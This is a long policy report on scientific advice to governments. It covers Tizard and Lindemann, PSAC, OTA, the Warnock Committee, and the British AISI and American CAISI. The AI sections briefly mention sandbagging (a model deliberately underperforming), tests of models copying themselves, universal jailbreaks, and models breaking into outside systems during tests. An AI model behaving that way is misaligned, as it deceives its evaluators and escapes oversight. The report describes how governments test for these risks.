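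Snow built his case on two former friends, Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann. Tizard, a chemist, chaired the Air Ministry committee that backed radar from 1935 and helped get a working system in place before the Battle of Britain. Lindemann, a physicist, had been close to Winston Churchill since 1921. After Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, Lindemann became his scientific adviser and Tizard lost most of his authority. That summer the government sent Tizard to the United States with Britain's radar secrets. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), Snow told his audience that Tizard's diary described the trip as a way of getting rid of a nuisance.

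The two clashed again over the bombing of Germany. On 30 March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a short calculation. Records of German raids on Hull, Birmingham and elsewhere suggested that a ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless. An average British bomber would drop about 40 tons in its lifetime, three tons on each of about 14 missions. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs fell on the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants, most of the 22 million people there would lose their homes. Lindemann thought this would break the country's spirit.

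Tizard replied on 20 April that the factories would probably deliver 7,000 bombers. He also pointed out that Lindemann had counted on every new bomber flying until the enemy destroyed it, which would leave Britain with no larger a force in 1943 than it already had. For both reasons, he halved the total tonnage. He then assumed that crews would get a quarter of their bombs onto the towns instead of half, which left about 50,000 tons hitting them, compared with Lindemann's 200,000. Tizard concluded that the bombing would do great damage but would not be decisive by the middle of 1943.

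Snow said that Tizard had found the estimate of destroyed houses five times too high, and that a survey after the war showed it to be ten times too high. Jardine sides with Snow but notes that people still argue over who was right. The more serious mistake may have been about morale, which neither man could settle by calculation. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of the Canadian air force's official history, reports that closer study of the raids on English cities found no panic. The raids had reduced production in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5 per cent.

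Snow's critics objected to other parts of the story. Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, called it "nonsense" and said that Lindemann had supported radar all along, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann*. In 1962, Snow accepted that Lindemann might have seen the value of radar from the start, but still accused him of nearly wrecking it by giving priority to his own gadgets, according to the Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*.

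The criticism about bombing is more damaging. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, defends Churchill and points out that the Air Staff had worked out its policy of bombing whole towns in late 1941, months before Lindemann's calculation. Churchill also had other scientific advisers, several of whom Lindemann had brought to his attention. Tizard did not oppose the policy in principle, but he thought it needed a much larger force and feared, as the navy did, that Britain would meanwhile lose the war at sea. According to the Government of Canada history, his objections and those of the physicist Patrick Blackett, along with pressure from the navy and army, led to an inquiry under a judge. The judge saw no reason to change the policy.

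Snow concluded that a country should never again tolerate "a scientific overlord", however wise, and his conclusion still holds fairly well after these corrections. Lindemann's paper arrived when members of Parliament and the other services were attacking the bombing campaign, and it gave the campaign's supporters a simple numerical argument. Churchill circulated it to the ministers and commanders on his Defence Committee. Tizard sent his reply to Lindemann and to the air minister, who had already found Lindemann's figures convincing. Blackett later wrote of a "haunting sense of personal failure" and wondered whether he and Tizard could have changed the decision by being more persuasive. They would also have needed someone to present their figures to Churchill as an equal alternative to Lindemann's.

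### The President's Science Advisory Committee

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, US President Eisenhower moved a neglected panel of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). He also appointed a full-time science adviser, James Killian of MIT. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes PSAC members supervising panels of several hundred scientists in all, with a full-time staff of about a dozen. The advisory system's main purpose was to give the president and his budget officials a check on the sometimes self-serving proposals from government agencies.

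Nuclear testing was an early example. Eisenhower had heard mostly from the Atomic Energy Commission and from weapons scientists such as Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, until Killian told him in April 1958 that PSAC thought a ban would be to America's advantage. That summer two PSAC members, James Fisk and Robert Bacher, went to Geneva with Ernest Lawrence to meet Soviet and other experts. The experts agreed that up to 170 land stations and ten ships would have a good chance of detecting underground explosions down to about five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban, and from November the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years.

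American tests that October undermined the technical agreement. They produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had expected, so more explosions would have been hard to distinguish from earthquakes using the proposed network. Diplomats then argued for years about inspections. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where countries could detect them without inspectors, but allowed them underground. PSAC had given Eisenhower a reason to think a ban was feasible when his other advisers said it was not. Public fear of fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis probably contributed at least as much to the treaty as PSAC's advice.

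The committee's trouble began when its members disagreed with presidents in public. The federal government had been supporting a supersonic airliner since 1963. *Advice and Dissent* traces the project to the aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force, which feared that the Soviet Union or Britain and France would dominate the market. An early assessment had found no economic justification for the airliner. In 1969 a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin reviewed the project for President Nixon and recommended that the government stop funding it. The White House kept the panel's report secret. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Representative Henry Reuss, who had been asking about the report, that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that it was "highly critical". Primack and von Hippel think DuBridge meant to deceive Reuss.

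Garwin, by then a member of PSAC, testified against the airliner as a private citizen, without revealing what his panel had written. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, and the White House released the report that August after a lawsuit. Garwin was one of many opponents, including economists, environmental groups and Senator William Proxmire.

Missile defence was a more sensitive subject. In 1968 Garwin and Hans Bethe, a former PSAC member, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat the planned system with decoys and other cheap devices. The next year three former presidential science advisers criticised Safeguard, Nixon's version of the system. The Senate split evenly on an amendment to stop it, and the system went ahead.

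In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was abolishing PSAC and its staff office. Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, took over some of their work. Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002) calls the public challenges from current and former PSAC members "an immediate reason" for the decision. But Nixon waited more than three years after the vote on Safeguard, and he was cutting back other White House offices at the same time. He could also get technical advice on weapons from the Pentagon, whose scientists worked for him. The dissent probably made PSAC easy to give up, and no law prevented him from abolishing it.

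Less than three weeks after Ford replaced Nixon in August 1974, the president of the National Academy of Sciences asked for a new arrangement to bring scientific advice back to the White House. Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 1976, and every later president has kept it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress had its own complaint about presidential experts. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett said that committees too often relied on the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers legislators' requests for information. In October 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology.

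A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set OTA's policies and appointed its director for up to six years. A committee chair or the board could request a study, or the director could start one after consulting the board. A chair could also pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member, but an ordinary legislator could not order a study. Staff worked on each study with contractors and a panel of outside experts and interested groups, then sent drafts out for review. The finished report described several policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend any. OTA produced about 750 assessments and shorter papers. It had at most 143 permanent staff in its last decade, and its budget reached $21.3 million.

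A full OTA study could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a Republican and former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that reports had too often come out well after Congress had decided. OTA's staff tried to compensate with briefings, testimony and interim papers, which may have been more useful to a committee than the final report.

It is hard to show that Congress acted on the studies. The Congressional Research Service credits OTA with helping to shape laws on energy, health care, the environment and national security, but relies largely on what legislators said about the office. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* calls the reports vital in evaluating the Clean Air Act, but that does not show that they changed the law. Lie detectors are a more concrete case. In 1983 OTA found little scientific support for using them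 to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Unions had wanted such a ban for years, so the study may mainly have given them better arguments.

OTA's most disputed paper was also about missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles. The next year Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote for OTA that the prospect of such a shield was too remote to guide policy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence in general but accused it of political bias on this subject. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking OTA over the subject in 1988.

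Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own agencies. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that closed OTA, said "I admit OTA has done a good job" but argued that other agencies duplicated its work. Some members tried to save part of the office by moving it into CRS with about two-thirds of its budget. The House accepted a transfer at one point, but a Senate committee objected that the merger would damage CRS, and the final law provided only enough money to close OTA. It is unclear how much the old quarrel over missile defence contributed. The official reason was duplication, but a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* said Republicans opposed bringing OTA back mainly because they believed it was biased.

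Congress had expected CRS, the National Academies and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) to fill the gap. In 2001 it set aside up to $500,000 for GAO to try one technology assessment, and GAO produced a report on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. GAO produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, then created a science and technology team that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. The law that created OTA is still in force. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart the office, but the final budget left the money out.

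### The Warnock Committee

A temporary committee in Britain had a more lasting effect than OTA or PSAC. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Oldham in 1978, and no British law covered the human embryos that doctors could create in a laboratory. In 1982 the government asked Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, to chair a committee of inquiry. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and one embryo researcher, the biologist Anne McLaren.

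The hardest question was whether scientists could experiment on embryos at all. The committee began divided, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, but most members came to accept that doctors could not improve IVF without research, though they still wanted a firm limit. The Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab* describes McLaren as crucial to the outcome. Biologists could point to the primitive streak, a line that appears at about two weeks and marks where the spinal cord will later form. Until about then an embryo can split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. The nervous system begins to develop a few days later, so an embryo under the limit could not feel pain.

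Warnock insisted on a limit in days because anyone could check it, whereas scientists could argue about whether an embryo had reached a certain stage. The July 1984 report proposed making it a crime to keep a live embryo for research beyond 14 days. It also proposed a licensing body to inspect clinics and laboratories. Three members rejected all embryo research, and four others objected to creating embryos specially for it.

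The committee's reasoning did not satisfy everyone. Someone who believes an embryo has a full right to life from fertilisation will find a 14-day limit no better than a 40-day one, and someone who cares only about pain could accept a later limit. The committee was looking for a rule that people who disagreed about the embryo could live with. It never said that an embryo suddenly gains moral status on day 14, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14 day rule Ethical considerations* points out. An American advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979, but it never became US law (Baker Institute, 2022), so the choice of 14 days cannot by itself explain why the limit became law in Britain.

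Parliament first came close to banning embryo research. In February 1985 the Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to a bill by the MP Enoch Powell that would have stopped it. Opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay the bill until it ran out of time. Later that year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary authority that licensed work under Warnock's rules. Scientists, doctors and patients also formed a campaign group, Progress. The government consulted the public again, and in 1987 it promised Parliament a free choice between a ban and licensed research.

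In April 1990, days before the main Commons vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid a serious inherited disease. MPs backed embryo research by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November, and the regulator it created opened in 1991. The six-year delay that frustrated the scientists probably helped them. If ministers had rushed out a bill in 1985, Parliament might well have banned the research, but by 1990 MPs could see a working system of licences and a medical benefit.

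The 14-day rule has lasted partly because it restricted researchers so little. According to a Nuffield Council on Bioethics paper, no laboratory came near the limit until 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for almost two weeks. The rule now blocks experiments that scientists could do. Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day limit should be extended to 28 days* argues for doubling the limit and says many people regard 14 days as an arbitrary compromise from a time when anti-abortion views were strong. The Nuffield Council began a review of the rule and published its early evidence in *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025).

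### Does speaking out cost advisers their influence?

| Adviser | Access | Independence | Legal footing | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindemann | Constant, to the prime minister | Low: a friend and ally | Churchill's trust, and later a ministerial post | Until Churchill lost office in 1945; back from 1951 to 1953 |
| PSAC | To the president, mainly through the science adviser | Fairly high: members had careers elsewhere | A presidential decision | 1957 to 1973 |
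| OTA | To congressional committees | High, under a board with equal numbers from each party | A statute, but with funding voted each year | 1972 to 1995 |
| Warnock Committee | To ministers and the public, through one report | High: the chair had no stake in the research | Appointment by ministers | Two years, as planned; its regulator still exists |

OTA's statute protected it less than its founders might have hoped, because Congress could stop its funding without changing the law. The British regulator is in a stronger position because it gets most of its income from licence fees and clinics need its permission to operate. Ministers announced in 2010 that they would abolish it but later dropped the plan. Jardine, who wrote about Snow's lectures, was its chair at the time.

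Scientists who advise governments are often told that they will lose their influence if they speak out in public. PSAC is the best evidence for this. A president has reason to tell his advisers less if he expects them to testify against him. Lindemann, who was loyal to Churchill, kept his position.

The rest of the record fits the claim badly. Tizard kept his objections inside the government and lost anyway. OTA avoided recommending policies for two decades, and Congress still closed it. *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia article, argues that this neutrality made the office harder to defend in 1995 because it looked like one more source of information. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time of the closure, similarly suggests that OTA's responses to its first critics limited how it could answer the same charges later. The political scientist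 Bruce Bimber argued instead, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), that neutrality was a sensible way to survive among so many committees with rival aims. Both could be true, since neutrality can help an office avoid making enemies but may not win it supporters who will fight for its budget.

Garwin's career is also evidence against the claim. He advised administrations of both parties and chaired the State Department's arms control advisory board until the George W. Bush administration dismissed the whole board in 2001, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001). He was still an official adviser three decades after he testified against the airliner. But Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and governments may be less forgiving of advisers they can easily replace.

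Keeping quiet can also waste good advice. DuBridge could play down the Garwin report because Reuss could not read it, and if PSAC's members had all stayed silent, Congress would have had only the White House's version. Warnock avoided this problem because the government published her report. She entered the House of Lords in 1985 and defended her proposals there and in print. She was promoting a plan before ministers had taken sides on it, whereas the PSAC dissenters were attacking programmes the president had already adopted. That difference seems to matter more than whether an adviser spoke in public.

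Four cases are too few to settle the question, and they probably understate what discreet advisers achieve. Killian's private advice on the test ban is known mainly from memoirs and declassified papers, and many similar conversations must have left no record. Before accepting a post, including one on today's AI panels, a scientist can still reduce the risk by asking whether the government must publish the advice and whether members may discuss it afterwards.

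## What can AI specialists do in government testing institutes?

Since 2023 Britain and the United States have hired AI specialists to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. These specialists produce evidence themselves, whereas most of the advisers who served Churchill, Eisenhower and Congress interpreted evidence that other people had gathered. The two governments announced their institutes within about a week of each other, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three years later the British institute is at the centre of government and has a growing budget, while the American one has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its results.

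Testers first need access to a model, ideally before its developer releases it. They set the model tasks in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and score how well it does. They also attack its safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that get the model to help with something it should refuse. Some newer tests check whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. Others look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to appear less capable than it is.

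### How Britain recruited its testers

In April 2023 Nitarshan Rajkumar put his PhD on hold to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), recruited by its secretary of state, Michelle Donelan. That month the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair in June, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

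Hogarth measured progress by adding up the years the Taskforce's researchers had spent on frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure is odd because it doesn't capture what the researchers produced, but it does show that the Taskforce hired quickly.

Some recruits kept their old jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to design tests of social harms. By October the Taskforce had eleven partner organisations, including ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Several developers had promised in June to give the government early access to their models, so researchers could expect to do work that few people outside the companies could.

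Hogarth wrote in the October report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that persuading leading researchers to join had been the hardest challenge, and that the government could compete with companies on mission but not on money. By 2025 the institute was advertising technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, made up of an ordinary civil service salary and a large technical allowance. That was generous for British officials but far less than frontier companies paid.

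The Taskforce had no general exemption from civil service rules. The Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's, and recruits had to follow the usual policies on conflicts of interest and the jobs they could take after leaving. But the Taskforce had powerful backers. Hogarth reported to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as well as to Donelan, and its director, Ollie Ilott, had just been running Sunak's private office for domestic policy. A colleague who knew how to get a decision out of Downing Street was probably more useful to researchers new to government than an exemption would have been.

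The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. Six months later it had more than 30 technical researchers and was planning an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

### Jade Leung

Jade Leung has risen further by this route than any other AI safety specialist in Britain. In 2019 she finished a doctoral thesis at Oxford on who would govern AI, and she worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based there. She then led OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI, which covered regulation, international agreements and safety protocols for future systems. She joined the Taskforce in October 2023 and was AISI's chief technology officer by the following May. In 2025 Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser.

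Leung took about seven months to reach a senior technical post and about two years to reach the prime minister. She already had years of relevant experience, from a time when few people studied AI governance, and she joined when the Taskforce badly needed staff. Someone with similar qualifications who applied today would probably face more competition and rise more slowly.

At the end of September 2026 she stepped back from both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce which, unlike Hogarth's team of the same name, runs the government's overall AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), adds that she would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

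The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Leung with building AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. The zones have little to do with preventing severe harm and might even speed up AI development. An adviser to the prime minister has to serve all of the government's aims for AI, so a safety specialist in the job would probably spend much of their time on work other than safety.

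Ministers' farewell tributes are also weak evidence of influence, because they are almost always kind. AISI itself is better evidence, although Hogarth, Ilott and several research directors built it too. Leung's private advice to two prime ministers may have mattered more than any of this, but outsiders cannot judge it.

### What the British tests changed

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 advanced models in its first two years, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Adam Beaumont, then its director (Beaumont, 2025). Beaumont also described a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. AISI's engineers wrote Inspect, free software for running safety tests that other governments, companies and academics now use. In AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, success rates rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in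 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Testers' clearest effect on companies has been on their safeguards. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI's testers found dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. These weaknesses included universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests rather than just one. Developers fixed some serious flaws of this kind before launching the affected model.

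Safeguards have improved since AISI began. The trends report compares two models released six months apart: experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the better-protected model's safeguards against certain malicious requests. But protection varies widely between models, and AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Developers also test their own models, pay others to attack them, and have good reason to fear a scandal, so they would have made some of these improvements without AISI, though nobody outside the companies can say how many.

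It is harder to find decisions that ministers took because of the tests. No British law makes developers submit their models to AISI, which can warn ministers that a model is dangerous but cannot order a company to delay a release. Unlike the European Union's AI Office, it has no AI law to enforce. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's work had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Her criticism is a little unfair to the testers, who concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control, but it is a reasonable objection to relying on voluntary testing.

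Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. Its position is probably difficult partly because its testers depend on companies for early access. If their findings were used to justify strict rules, some companies might share less, at least until a law compelled them to share.

Spending is the most visible decision that AISI's work may have influenced. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. AISI's findings on biology may well have strengthened the case for the laboratory. But The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the announcement came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical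 flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Models had also broken into outside systems during tests that summer. Ministers might have provided the money after such events even if AISI had published nothing. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) points to lobbying as another possible explanation. The trade body had asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission and calls the result a "welcome win".

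AISI's staff also brief national security officials and run exercises in which departments practise for AI emergencies. This may be among their most useful work, but outsiders won't learn how useful it is unless an emergency happens. AISI provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks, which drew on representatives of 30 countries. The report gave governments a common account of the evidence but did not oblige them to act on it.

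### The American institute

President Biden had the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency best known for measurement standards. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began. He had also joined the British Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, alongside the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A fairly small network of specialists was helping to build both institutes, much like the network Haas described in the ozone negotiations.

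Christiano's job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. A month before his appointment, the news site VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over it. They feared that Christiano's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity.

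In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release. By the end of the year the institute had tested one model from each company jointly with AISI and published the results. The reports came out in the institutes' names, so readers cannot tell which methods or findings were Christiano's. Getting this access from rival companies was an achievement because the institute had no power to demand it, but no company is known to have held back a model because of the results.

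Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's complaint that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But Lutnick kept the centre and told it to keep evaluating models.

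Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months earlier, under a Labour government that was friendlier to the institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a Commons committee that "security" better described the focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. In both countries specialists could keep doing much of the same work under a name the new ministers preferred, so the renamings cannot explain what happened next.

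### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. Burns was a technical researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his research included how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He was out within days, and reporters disagree about whether he had started the job.

The White House asked Burns to resign as director after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report. A Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also says he had been in the job for days, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says four days. Mitchell, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, reported instead that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the Commerce Department picked someone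 else. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The Daily Signal had first written that he would leave CAISI, then corrected the story.

These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. New employees often finish their paperwork after their first day, and a department that had just lost a director because of White House pressure would have reason to describe him as a candidate. Either way, he had no time to change anything at CAISI.

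His connection with Anthropic is the most likely reason for his removal, though the Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's new Mythos model by April, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites.

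People can reasonably object to putting a recent employee of one company in charge of testing all of them. Governments usually respond by keeping the person out of certain decisions or making them sell their shares. Leung joined the British Taskforce directly from OpenAI, under the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. His career in government research didn't protect him for long either, and he resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. But in April the Commerce Department had introduced him as CAISI's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and the statement that Mitchell quotes doesn't suggest a short stay. Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, became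 acting director. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by November.

### How CAISI lost its public role

CAISI had stopped publishing before Fall left. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026).

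Hindustan Times reports that within a week Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order. The White House had also made CAISI remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI staff continued to test models internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

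CAISI had influential defenders. OpenAI called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open results helped American researchers, and that CAISI had exposed serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI had still not resumed publishing by early November.

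Support for having the US government test frontier models was growing just as the specialists who had developed the tests were losing control of them. Mythos and other models that can carry out cyberattacks probably did more to persuade the White House than anything CAISI had written. The new process also covers less. Budd's letter describes it as measuring cyber capability, while CAISI's staff had also studied biological and other threats.

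CAISI's tests have no clear link to the administration's biggest decisions. SAN reports that in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from its two strongest models on national security grounds. The order, which the department lifted almost three weeks later, was one of the most forceful steps either government has taken over a frontier model. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* describes CAISI as on the sidelines of such decisions. CAISI was also not part of Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws. Its studies of Chinese models may have helped officials who wanted to restrict those models, but by July the administration had shelved several proposals to do so.

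### Why the institutes diverged

Political sponsorship seems to have made the most difference. Sunak treated the British institute as his own project and lent it one of his senior officials. Starmer kept it after Labour won the 2024 election, and Andy Burnham gave it more money within months of succeeding him. After Biden left office, the American institute no longer had a president with a stake in it, and his successor's officials fought over it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, to manage CAISI jointly with him around the time Burns was removed.

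Funding followed sponsorship, so it is not really a separate cause. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is a small sum for the country where most frontier companies are based, and it would not pay for many researchers who could otherwise work at one.

Partisan association hurt the American specialists much more than the British ones. Many Republicans connected "AI safety" with Biden's regulation, and Burns's former employer was also in open conflict with the Pentagon. In Britain a Conservative government founded the institute and a Labour one expanded it. By November 2026 Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's adviser on AI, was one of its two directors and wrote to a Labour prime minister in that role (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister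 Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). A Trump administration would be very unlikely to let Biden's AI adviser run CAISI. AISI has also changed directors more than once since 2023, but without a public fight over their loyalties.

Neither institute has a statute of its own, so the law explains less than one might expect. Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST, which would make it harder to abolish. But Trump has not tried to abolish it. A statute would have helped last summer only if it had also required CAISI to publish its findings or protected its director from dismissal. Even then, Congress could have cut off its funding, as it did with OTA.

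Where the companies are based may also matter. A harsh American assessment could affect the military, the stock market and competition with China, so powerful officials have more reason to want control of it. British ministers have much less to lose from a report about a model built in San Francisco. Nobody can say precisely how much each factor contributed, because there are only two institutes to compare and most of the factors favour Britain.

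### Closer to political leaders

The British and American governments both brought their AI testers closer to the head of government in 2026. In July, Burnham dissolved DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In October, a report emerged that the White House planned to take in three senior officials from the American centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), who would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited by ABC News.

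The case for such moves is that testers can affect decisions only if decision-makers listen to them. Supporters of the American arrangement told reporters that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's recent history partly supports this view, because it had little influence while it sat in Commerce and other agencies took over its subject. Britain's DSIT also struggled at first to persuade other departments to do what it wanted.

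Critics in the United States fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the president or the technology industry. Critics in Britain worry more about disruption. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argues that reorganisations cost time and money, and that the AI minister's responsibilities are now split between two departments. Dunlop also points out that the government's digital service struggled to change other departments when it was based in the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre of government does not guarantee influence over the rest of it.

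Informal reporting to the White House is also riskier for specialists, because an official there can pressure them without taking responsibility for the result. CAISI had already stopped publishing when the White House told it to, even though it was formally part of Commerce, so being in a separate department gave it little protection. Burnham announced the British change publicly, and ministers answer to Parliament for AISI's work. But AISI's independence has hardly been tested, because its published findings have mostly suited ministers, who can present them as proof that Britain takes the risks seriously. No law would stop a future government from keeping an awkward report secret.

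AISI's staff must also keep some distance from the companies they test. The government's new biosecurity programme is due to receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. There is no sign that this has affected any test, but it gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with both companies. Specialists can protect some of their work by publishing their methods early. Anyone can use Inspect for free, so researchers elsewhere could keep running tests with it even if a government told AISI to stop publishing.

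## What can career officials and political appointees change?

A government test affects a company only when some rule or decision depends on the result. Officials in ordinary departments write most of those rules, and aides to presidents and prime ministers help decide which ones go ahead. These officials and aides spend most of their time drafting, attending meetings and dealing with other departments' objections, and few do research. An AI specialist in one of these jobs can settle questions that never reach a minister.

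### How officials shape a rule

An official's influence on a decision often starts with drafting the options. A minister or agency head facing a decision usually gets a short paper that sets out a few courses of action and recommends one. Whoever writes it chooses which options to leave out and which drawbacks to consider. The decision-maker can ask for other options but rarely has time to design them.

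Definitions determine whom a rule covers. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and data exchange speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later officials removed data exchange speed from the definition, and the A800 came under the controls too.

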